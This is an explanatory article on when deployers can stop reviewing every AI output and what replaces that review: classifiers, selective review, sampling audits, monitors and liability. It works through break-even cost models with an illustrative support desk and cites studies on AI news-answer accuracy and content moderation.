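# Replacing human review of AI outputs when checking each one costs too much

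## Human review of AI outputs and what it does

Human review of AI outputs means having a person check what an AI system has produced, usually before it reaches anyone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write emails, summarise documents and answer customers. They sometimes make mistakes, such as getting a date wrong, inventing a rule or offering a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it. The simplest safeguard is per-output review, in which a person reads each output and approves, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the model with its customers, staff or users, pays for the review.

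Organisations vary a lot in how much AI output they review. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said that employees review everything it produces before use. About as many said that employees check a fifth of it or less, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*.

High volume makes full review hard to sustain. Tate and Yang write in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that one person with a model can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They estimate that the author of a draft used to do about 80% of the total work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have now swapped. The figures are impressions from an industry panel rather than measurements, though the direction is plausible. Once outputs reach hundreds of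 thousands a month, a deployer may find that reading them all costs more than the errors would, and look for a replacement for human reviewers. The choice of replacement depends on what the reviewers were doing, and a reviewer does several jobs in a single reading.

### Where a person can stand

An online shop's support desk sends a million replies a month (the desk and all its figures are illustrative). A customer asks whether they can still return a pair of boots after five weeks. Software passes the question to a model along with the shop's instructions. The model looks up the order and the returns policy and drafts an answer. The draft goes out, and the customer acts on it.

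Real systems work in much the same way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the customer support system at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. The bank rewrites its procedures for human agents as step-by-step routines for the model, gives the model tools to fetch customer records or reissue a card, and lets it answer on its own. When the model's confidence is low, the system passes the conversation and its history to a human agent.

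A person can approve every reply before it is sent. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate, because no output takes effect without them. They contrast the gate with a switch, a person who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. Nubank's agents, who handle exceptions, don't fit neatly into either category. Nothing goes out in the conversations that reach them until they act, but they have no role in the rest.

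In the remaining position, further back, a person watches totals. Nubank tracks how likely customers are to recommend the bank after a support contact, and what share of requests the automated channel resolves without a human. Neither number counts errors, since a customer may give a high mark to a friendly answer that is wrong. Raising one can also lower the other, since a company can, as Gupta and colleagues point out, raise its satisfaction score just by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to people. Someone watching totals can change only later replies. Baum and Laux count control as in time if a person can step in before the output takes effect, however long that takes, so a batch of drafts that waits overnight for a supervisor still qualifies.

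Deployers move between these positions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech moved between them in live customer support. Software first recorded what operators did. A model trained on those records then proposed each next step, and operators had to approve any step that affected the customer, such as sending a message or closing the chat. Finally, a second model scored the proposals. Those above a threshold went ahead without a person, and operators handled the rest. In production, 45% of sessions finished with no operator involved. If quality drops for one type of request, that type goes back to operator approval.

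Many experienced software developers have apparently chosen to stop approving each action an AI coding agent takes, and instead watch it and interrupt when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, found that newer users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. A support desk can't easily do the same, because a developer is present while the agent works and can undo much of what it does, whereas a reply to a customer is sent within seconds and can't be recalled. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions it sampled as irreversible, and its example was an email to a customer.

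These positions are roles rather than people, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say of oversight generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. One operator might approve drafts in the morning and review the week's complaint figures in the afternoon. Being assigned to approve outputs also doesn't make someone good at reviewing them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Baum and Laux consider a person who approves everything without judgement to be part of the system rather than an overseer of it.

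### Counting errors

A deployer needs a few measures to compare a tired reviewer with a fresh one or with software. Suppose the example desk runs 1,000 replies through a human or automatic check, and an expert with unlimited time then determines which replies were wrong.

| | Check flags the reply | Check passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound replies | 48 | 912 | 960 |
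| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before any check, here 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check detects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly flags, here 48 of 960, or 5%. An escaped error is a wrong output that reaches its recipient or takes effect uncorrected. If someone fixes everything the check flags, 10 in 1,000 outputs are escaped errors, or 1%, which is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors the check misses (4% × 25%). At a million replies a month, there would be 10,000 escaped errors a month.

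Correct replies outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, 48 of the 78 flags are false alarms. More than half of the effort spent on flagged replies therefore goes to correct ones.

In ordinary operation, the desk sees only the bottom row, which shows that the check flagged 78 replies and passed 922. A careful second look at the flagged replies would separate the 30 errors from the 48 correct replies. To find the other ten errors, somebody would have to read replies that the check has already passed.

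### Four jobs in one reading

Lawyers have thought about what a human in the loop is for longer than most deployers have. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count nine roles that a lawmaker might have in mind, among them correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing things down and preserving jobs. Several of these matter more for a parole decision than for a question about boots. For everyday outputs four functions do most of the work: preventing an error from taking effect, measuring how often errors occur, correcting individual cases, and carrying responsibility. (Measurement isn't among the nine.)

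People usually think of human review as a way to prevent errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. With no human involved, it accused people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking tax refunds and wages from those who didn't answer. A later audit found that 93% of its findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, the figure was 44%. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, but the comparison suggests that reviewers stopped many false accusations, even though they let many others through.

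Reviewing every output allows measurement with almost no extra work, because each approval or rejection leaves a record. But a rejection rate is not an error rate, because operators also reject outputs for reasons other than errors. At T-Tech, operators accepted only 50.8% of the messages that the model drafted. Borovkov and colleagues analysed 9,370 rejected suggestions of all kinds and attributed 37.2% of the rejections to operators' preferences or to optional steps. In the table above, the desk's true error rate is 4%, but counting all flags would put it at 7.8%, and counting only the justified flags would put it at 3%.

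Correcting a case means more than stopping it. If a reviewer blocks the wrong answer about the boots, the customer has no answer until someone writes the right one. A reviewer who edits drafts does both at once. Correction can also come after a decision has taken effect, and the largest example is content moderation, in which social media platforms enforce their rules on what users post. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. Users choose which decisions to appeal, so that 30% isn't an error rate either.

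Appeals depend on somebody noticing the error. A user whose post has vanished can usually tell, but a customer wrongly told that the return window has closed may just keep the item. Fixing cases one at a time also leaves their cause in place. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that moderation needs more proactive and continuous governance than individual error correction allows, and that regulators should look at the decisions made before any single case arises.

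Human review also affects who is held responsible for an output. A model can't hold duties or pay damages, so, as Tate and Yang put it, final accountability falls on humans, most often on the organisation that uses the tool. Within the organisation, it tends to fall on whoever handled the output last. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A person who had little control over the automated system takes the blame, which protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

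Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it, and it showed which station had control in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed it was the wrong station. The captain had chosen a manual mode, unaware that it removed safeguards. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the same system across its destroyers. The stakes at a support desk are far lower, but an operator who approves hundreds of drafts a day is in a similar position because their name is on every reply and they have time to think about few of them.

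### What each replacement can supply

An output classifier is an automated check that passes, blocks or holds a single output before release. It can prevent some errors from taking effect, but it does not supply the correct answer or count the errors it misses. Selective review sends a person only some outputs, chosen by risk, by confidence or by a classifier's flag. The reviewer can prevent or correct errors and answer for the result, but only for those outputs. To measure errors, the natural substitute for full review is a sampling audit, in which people check a random or weighted sample to estimate how many of all the outputs are wrong. Automated monitors, often other models, examine released outputs and their patterns and raise alerts. They provide a rough running measurement and direct people to cases that need correcting, but only after the errors have gone out. Liability, the legal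 duty to pay for harm, determines who is responsible. It prevents errors only indirectly, by giving the deployer a reason to pay for the other four methods.

A deployer that replaces its reviewers with a classifier and adds nothing else still prevents some errors but no longer has an error count, quite possibly without anyone having decided to give it up.

### Why content moderation is useful evidence

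Platforms had too much content for people to check years before deployers of language models did. Gillespie (2018), in *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable*, quotes a remark from inside Twitter that at its size "a one-in-a-million chance happens 500 times a day". That implies about 500 million tweets a day, so if 99.999% of them were harmless, about 5,000 a day would not be. Because no staff could read everything before it was published, the platforms turned to automated checks, user reports and appeals. Deployers of language models are now considering similar methods.

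In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop profiteering in the pandemic. Its automated systems then hampered volunteers sewing masks for medical staff, while scammers' mask advertisements kept running. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) concludes from this that platforms handling so much content will inevitably block some legitimate posts and miss some harmful ones, and that the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. A support desk faces the same choice, with less at stake, when it sets a classifier's threshold.

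Moderation also has better public records than most uses of AI. EU law requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, and the first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also publishes its own figures. Companies that automate customer service have no such general duty, so the public mostly sees their results when they choose to release them.

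Platforms have automated moderation, but that doesn't prove it was wise to do so. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie notes that advocates of automation often justify it by sheer size, and doubts whether platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively.

The comparison with moderation also has limits, because moderation software classifies what people wrote, while the model at the support desk writes the outputs itself. A false alarm on a platform can silence someone who broke no rule, but at the desk it usually delays a reply and takes a few minutes of an operator's time. Many people who post forbidden material try to get past the filter, whereas a model's error about a returns policy is ordinarily just a mistake. The deployer can also change how the model writes, which a platform can't do with its users. One bad line in the shop's instructions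 can put the same mistake into every reply about returns, and rewriting that line can remove the mistake from all later replies.

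## Calculating whether reviewing every output pays

Reviewing an output always costs money, but it saves money only when the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. Reviewing every output pays if a deployer can expect to spend less per output with review than without it.

Without review, the expected loss is the error rate multiplied by the cost of an escaped error. With review, the deployer pays for the reading, pays to repair each error the reviewer catches, and still bears the full cost of each error the reviewer misses. Missed errors cost the same in both cases, so they drop out of the comparison. Review pays when:

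error rate × catch rate × (cost of an escaped error − cost of repair) > cost of one review

The repair cost comes off because someone still has to write the right answer after a reviewer stops the wrong one.

### The support desk's figures

A reviewer who costs $30 an hour spends two minutes on each of the example desk's million monthly replies, so each review costs $1. The model gets 2% of replies wrong (half the rate in the earlier table), and reviewers catch 70% of the errors. Repairing an error costs $2, while an error that reaches a customer costs the shop an average of $20 in refunds, repeat contacts and lost business. All these figures are illustrative.

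| Monthly cost | No review | Every reply reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading replies | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Repairing caught errors | $0 | $28,000 |
| Escaped errors | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $1,148,000 |

Reviewers stop 14,000 errors a month and save $18 on each, or $252,000 in total. The shop gets back about 25 cents for each dollar it spends on review. Reviewing takes around 33,000 hours of reading a month, or roughly 200 full-time staff.

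Reviewing every reply wouldn't pay even if reviewers caught every error, because the return would only rise to 36 cents. For it to pay, reviewers would have to finish a reply in about 30 seconds and still catch 70% of the errors.

The break-even error rate is the error rate below which reviewing every output costs more than it saves. For this desk it is $1 ÷ (0.70 × $18), or about 7.9%, roughly four times the model's actual rate of 2%. At that actual rate, reviewing every output saves money only if an escaped error costs more than $2 + $1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.70), or about $73.

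The cost of an escaped error is usually the hardest input to estimate. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) gives an example from a trucking company. A driver signs for ten cartons but collects nine. Searching for the missing carton costs about $25, sending a driver back costs $15, and holding the other nine costs $10. If the carton never turns up, the customer can claim its value, which may be from $10 to $1,000 or more. A support desk can likewise add up refunds, second contacts and staff time.

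Deming didn't think such a list could ever be complete. He believed that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness or the business lost because of it. He also guessed that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have decided against learning the statistical methods he later taught them.

The $73 figure partly addresses this objection, because the shop only needs to know whether an error's true cost is above or below $73. If lost goodwill doubled the cost of an error to $40, review would still lose money. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, similarly reports the error cost at which a decision changes and leaves readers to judge their own stakes.

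False alarms make review less worthwhile than the rule implies. If reviewers needlessly rewrite 5% of the correct replies at $2 each, the average cost of a review rises by about 10 cents, and the shop's net return per review falls from 25 cents to about 15.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers were making much the same calculation for parts long before it was needed for chatbots. Deming's version, from his book *Out of the Crisis*, is known as the all-or-none rule. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a guide from the software vendor SPC for Excel, explains that the rule uses the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The manufacturer inspects no parts if the share of bad parts is below that ratio, and every part if it is above.

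Deming describes a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad one cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, and each set used 60 circuits, so the company was wasting nearly $18 a set. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

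The desk's rule differs from Deming's mainly in including a catch rate. Deming assumes perfect inspection, which is more reasonable for a circuit on a test bench than for a person reading their two-hundredth reply of the day. His ratio leaves out the cost of a replacement part because the factory has to replace a bad part whether it finds it early or late. The desk's rule subtracts the repair cost for the same reason.

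The rule is to review every reply or none because it assumes that all replies are equally likely to be wrong and that reading one reveals nothing about the others. Under those assumptions, reading half the replies produces half the gain or loss of reading them all. Neither assumption holds exactly at a support desk. Some questions are riskier than others, and a reviewer who finds one wrong answer about returns may have found the bad instruction behind thousands of them. It can therefore make sense to read some replies even when reading all of them would lose money.

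Deming's rule also needs a stable process. Papadakis, an industrial inspection specialist who examined the rule in 1985, describes two critical assumptions: the factory monitors its process continuously, and no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. So even when the rule calls for no inspection, the factory still has to check enough to know that the defect rate hasn't changed. A language model's error rate can change overnight, for instance when the shop changes its returns policy and nobody updates the model's instructions. If errors jumped from 2% to 10%, full review would start to pay, but only until somebody corrected the instructions.

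In the manufacturing cases that Papadakis analysed, companies followed the rule, and inspecting everything saved them money where the rule called for it. Deming aimed to improve the process until full inspection could stop, but in several of these cases it remained necessary indefinitely. Some deployers may end up in the same position, with a model that is useful but never accurate enough at its task for them to stop reviewing every output.

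### Letting the reviewer decide how long to look

So far we have assumed that every review takes two minutes. In practice a reviewer can skim a reply or check each claim in it, and the sensible amount of checking depends on how often the AI is wrong. Lijo's model of this choice measures all losses in minutes and uses mathematics from search theory, which Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s.

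A draft contains an error with probability q. The time needed to find the error is random, with an average of κ (kappa) minutes, and a worker who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). This is called exponential detection. If κ is five minutes, the worker finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and 63% of the rest in the next five. The worker spends R minutes repairing an error they find and loses c minutes later to one they miss.

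At the start, checking finds errors at a rate of q/κ per minute, and each error found saves c − R minutes. A minute of checking saves more than a minute only if q is greater than κ/(c − R). Below that threshold, the worker shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes, and c is 600 minutes because the error takes ten hours to undo. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

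Above the threshold, the worker should keep checking until another minute of checking is no longer worth the time it takes. This happens when the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%, however high it was at the start. The table applies Lijo's formulas to models of different quality.

| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
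| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Replacing a model that is wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time saves eleven and a half minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape because the worker responds by spending less time checking. A better model reduces escaped errors only once it is good enough to use without review. Until then, a deployer that wants fewer escaped errors could make errors easier to find, for example by showing the relevant policy paragraph beside each reply. This lowers κ, which in turn lowers the threshold.

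The support desk's figures fit this model if κ is about 1.7 minutes, since two minutes of checking then catch 70% of errors. The $18 saved per caught error is worth 36 minutes of a reviewer's time, so the threshold error rate is about 4.6%. That is lower than the 7.9% for a fixed two-minute review because a check catches errors fastest in its first seconds. At a 6% error rate, a skim of about 26 seconds would pay, but a two-minute review would not. At the desk's actual rate of 2%, no check of any length pays.

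The 4.6% is probably too low for real replies, because a reviewer has to read the question before finding errors in the answer. Exponential detection assumes the reviewer can start finding them immediately. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the share of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the model improved.

Lijo also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, repairs introduce no new errors, there are no false alarms, and the worker sets the checking time in advance. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, escaped errors are 0.84% when the model is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better model. The prediction that escaped errors stay level remains untested, and Lijo's one experiment used AI reviewers rather than people.

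The worker also needs to know the true error rate, and overestimating the model's reliability loses more time than underestimating it. Suppose κ is five minutes and the model is wrong more than 8.5% of the time. A worker who believes the model is ten times more reliable than it is finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner, but loses 33.5 minutes overall because more errors escape. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes. This result is more secure than the constant escape rate, because under any detection curve a worker who trusts the model more never checks longer or lets fewer errors through. A desk that wants to stop reviewing should therefore first audit enough replies to know its error rate.

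### What cheap drafts change

The rule doesn't include the cost of writing a reply, so it can make sense to spend a dollar checking one that cost a cent to write. If the cost of drafting falls from ten cents to one, a wrong reply still costs the shop $20 and a reviewer still catches 70% of wrong replies, so review is worth as much as before.

As drafting gets cheaper, review becomes most of the remaining cost, whether or not it is worth paying for. Lijo calculates the effect for GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's draft. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can get at most 3.7 times faster, even when the drafts are instant and perfect. OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

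Easier drafting also increases the number of items to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) studies fields where anyone can submit work for review, such as patents. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Reviewers can check every item properly only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the hours they have. Beyond that point, they must skip some items or rush them all, so they catch a smaller share of the errors as more errors arrive.

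Suppose the support desk's volume doubles to two million replies while the number of reviewers stays at about 200. Each reply now gets one minute of review instead of two. Under exponential detection, the catch rate falls from 70% to about 45%, and escaped errors more than triple, from 6,000 a month to almost 22,000.

In Naito's model, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. If the review workload grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones it by 2.6 years. This assumes that growth keeps compounding, which is more plausible for patent applications than for a shop whose customers have a limited number of questions. Naito limits the argument to fields where submission is open and errors cause severe harm. If a desk hires reviewers in proportion to its volume, its catch rate stays the same and review returns 25 cents on the dollar whether the desk sends one million replies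 or ten million, so higher volume increases the total loss but doesn't cause it.

Review also delays each reply, which adds a cost whether the reply is correct or wrong. If the delay costs the shop an average of 10 cents a reply in abandoned purchases and repeat messages, the full cost of a review is $1.10 and the break-even error rate rises from 7.9% to 8.7%.

Waits grow sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews that average two minutes, a reply waits 8 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 38 minutes at 95%. Waits are much shorter when a large team shares one queue, but they still climb steeply near full capacity. The desk can keep waits short by paying reviewers for some idle time, which raises the cost of each review.

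### Rare, severe errors

A shop that estimates an average cost of $20 per escaped error is relying on errors it has already seen. Suppose that one wrong reply in 100,000 costs $5 million, perhaps because a customer reads in it that a recalled heater is safe and the heater starts a fire. The desk produces 20,000 wrong replies a month, so one this expensive would go out about every five months. Including it raises the average cost of an escaped error by $50, to $70, and review then returns 95 cents on the dollar instead of 25. But a three-month trial would more likely than not include no such reply, so the shop would keep using $20.

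Averages from ordinary records can therefore badly understate what review is worth. The deployer can still use the rule by calculating the result for each kind of error separately, with its own frequency, cost and catch rate, and adding the results. Dangerous errors may look plausible to a reviewer who hasn't heard of the recall. If reviewers catch 70% of ordinary errors but only 20% of dangerous ones, the return is 45 cents rather than 95.

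Severe errors may also be concentrated in a small part of the desk's work. Suppose they occur only in replies to questions about product safety, which make up 1% of the total. Reviewing those 10,000 replies costs $10,000 a month and, if reviewers catch 70% of the errors, prevents an expected $700,000 in losses. Reviewing the other 990,000 still prevents only about 25 cents in losses for each dollar spent. The danger of severe errors then justifies having people read the safety replies but not every reply, provided the desk can identify the safety replies.

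An average also counts one loss of $5 million the same as 250,000 losses of $20. A large retailer might accept that, but the single loss could bankrupt a small shop. The shop may reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. The average excludes harm to the customer with the heater, except where the shop has to pay for it.

Some severe errors will be of kinds nobody anticipated, and a desk can't pick out the replies that might contain them. Full review can catch some of these, but it loses $748,000 a month on the errors the shop knows about. If reviewers caught unforeseen errors as often as ordinary ones, those errors would have to cost the shop an average of about $1.07 million a month for full review to break even.

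## Why email, summaries and support lose their reviewers

The break-even rule gives different results for email, summaries and customer support, mostly because they take different amounts of time to check. Suppose the shop in the support desk example also sends 300,000 automatic emails a month about late parcels and expiring warranties, and uses a model to summarise 100,000 long customer histories for its staff. A reviewer can check an email in one minute, but a summary takes ten because the reviewer also has to read the history. As before, reviewers cost $30 an hour, catch 70% of errors and spend $2 repairing each one. All the figures in the table are illustrative except the price of support, which is what vendors charged in October 2026.

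| | Automatic email | Summary of a long record | Support reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a month | 300,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Price per output | About 1 cent | About 5 cents | $0.90 to $0.99 per resolved chat |
| Time to check | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cost of one check | $0.50 | $5 | $1 |
| Delay tolerated | Hours | Seconds for a search answer, a day for meeting notes | Seconds in chat, hours by email |
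| Cost of an error | A few dollars for a wrong date, thousands for leaked records | Depends on what the reader does next | $20 on average |
| Who bears it | The recipient or the person whose data leaked, then the shop | The reader and anyone the reader's decision affects | The customer, then the shop |
| Can the recipient see it? | Usually if the email was meant for someone else, seldom if it makes a false promise | Rarely, and hardly ever if something is missing | Only if they know the policy |
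| Break-even error rate, if an error costs $20 | 4% | 40% | 7.9% |
| Error cost above which review pays, if 2% are wrong | $38 | $359 | $73 |

If an error costs $20, reviewing every email saves money when more than one in 25 is wrong, but reviewing every summary saves money only when more than two in five are wrong. A summariser that bad would not be worth keeping, so reviewing every long summary will rarely save money if the summariser is good enough to use.

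The last row counts only the deployer's losses. Suppose the average email error does $50 of harm, $20 to the shop and $30 to its customers. Review would then be worth its cost to the shop and its customers combined, since $50 is more than $38, but the shop would still lose money on it.

### Email

Many AI-written emails are drafts that a person reviews before sending. The sender is well placed to review them because they know what they meant to say and to whom. If writing a message takes four minutes and checking a draft takes one, the sender saves three minutes and every output is still reviewed, as long as the sender reads each draft.

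No person reads each automatic email before it goes out. Companies have sent such email for decades, but from templates in which only names and dates changed, so one careful reading could cover 300,000 messages. When a model writes each message afresh, a reviewer who checks one learns much less about the next. A shop that emails customers about late parcels should probably keep using a template.

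Review catches some email errors better than others. A message addressed to the wrong customer may have nothing wrong in its text, so a reviewer who sees only the text will pass it. Software can compare the address with the order for every message, better than a reviewer can and at almost no cost. A false promise, such as a free repair that the warranty doesn't cover, is visible in the text, but only a reviewer who knows the warranty will spot it. The recipient has no reason to complain until the shop refuses to honour the promise.

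Disclosing customer data is usually the most expensive error. If the model pastes one customer's address and payment history into an email to another, the recipient may notice at once, but the first customer may never find out. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Some automatic email is therefore worth checking before it is sent. Suppose one in 1,000 messages containing personal records discloses something to the wrong person, at a cost of $5,000 each time. If the reviewer can see who each message is going to, a 50-cent check that catches 70% of these disclosures saves an average of $3.50 per message, seven times what it costs. Price quotations and replies to legal complaints are also worth checking, because there are few of them and one wrong figure can be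 expensive.

### Summaries

A summary saves time because the reader skips the source. If a record takes ten minutes to read and its summary takes one, the summary saves nine minutes. Someone who checks the summary against the record spends eleven minutes and would have been better off reading only the record. Ahuja (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Checking Problem* after testing models on financial paperwork. A tool is worth using even with full review when checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when it copies fixed fields out of a document, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as making the judgement.

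Checking each sentence of a summary against the source is quicker than reading the whole source, but it finds only false statements. Suppose a customer's history includes a report that a heater burned their hand, and the summary leaves it out. Every sentence in the summary can still be true, so a reviewer will find the omission only by reading the history or already knowing what is in it.

Omissions also escape automatic scoring. Ahuja had four models summarise real regulatory filings and scored the summaries mechanically, by whether the passages they cited occurred in the filing. Accuracy was 96.4%, but this method has no way to count what a summary left out. Some versions of the test also made the models state their confidence in each item. If you took one correct item and one incorrect item, the correct one had the higher confidence about 52% of the time, which is barely better than a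 coin toss. A reviewer who wanted to check only the doubtful items would have had almost nothing to go on. (The test was small, so the exact figure could easily move.)

Review takes much less time if the checker already knows the source. Someone who attended a meeting can check its summary in a couple of minutes, and may remember a decision that the summary left out. One attendee can do this for every absent colleague. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check a summary of the visit in the same way.

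That doesn't help with a summary of ten years of medical records that the doctor has never read. If the doctor's time costs $120 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $20. With 2% of summaries wrong, the check pays for itself only if an error costs more than about $1,430 on average. That seems plausible for a summary that guides treatment, where a missing allergy could kill someone, but not for one that helps a receptionist book the right clinic.

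Notification summaries condense several phone alerts into a line. Users could check a summary against the original alerts in seconds, but it is meant to save them from opening those alerts. No company could have a reviewer check the summaries first, because the alerts are private and lose their value within minutes. In December 2024, Apple's software turned BBC alerts into a false headline that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the feature for news apps the next month.

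Search summaries usually come with links that let readers check them, but few readers seem to do so. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

### How often AI news answers are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, chosen from ones audiences had asked, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers, collected in May and June 2025, for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant.

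The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and a problem of any size in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Some made claims that the cited page didn't support, and others gave no source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. The EBU reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, so Gemini raised the average a great deal.

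The 20% for accuracy is closer than the 45% to the error rate the break-even rule needs, because an answer can be correct and still lack a link. The test may also have produced more sourcing problems than ordinary use would, because each question included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting was at stake, but they also knew the stories, so they were better able to notice missing context than an ordinary reader would have been.

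Results depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37%, though the method changed somewhat between the two.

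The EBU (2025) hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis but seems not to have repeated it in 2026. Advanced Television's July report, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gives the 2025 figures.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a successor, though it is a different kind of test. The researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The questions were drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best got 95.6%. When the researchers removed the answer options in a smaller trial, accuracy fell by 16% to 17% on average. Over 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none, rather than misreading the right one.

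This doesn't mean that the 45% has fallen below 10%. Suzgun and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could find one fact, which it can do while leaving out context that a journalist would consider essential. Their questions were also better formed than many real ones. When they added a false detail to the question, accuracy for models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how AI tools respond to false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results, which people get without asking, did worse.

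Much of the harm from a wrong AI news answer falls on people who can't check it beforehand. Just over a third of UK adults told the BBC they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. The broadcaster therefore loses reputation over text it never saw. The AI company could review the answer, but one more error costs it very little, so it has almost no financial reason to.

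A newsroom that publishes its own AI summaries can afford to check them much more easily. If it spends $5 checking a summary that 10,000 people will read, the check costs a twentieth of a cent per reader.

### Support and the price of a resolution

Vendors now charge about as much for an automated support conversation as the shop would pay to review one reply. *36 AI Customer Service Statistics for 2026 (With Sources)* (Owen, 2026), a page published by the vendor Lorikeet, lists current prices. Fin, a support agent now owned by Salesforce, costs $0.99 per "outcome". Lorikeet charges $0.90 or $0.99 for a resolved chat, email or text conversation and $1.20 or $1.50 for a phone call, on plans that cost $2,100 or $5,100 a month.

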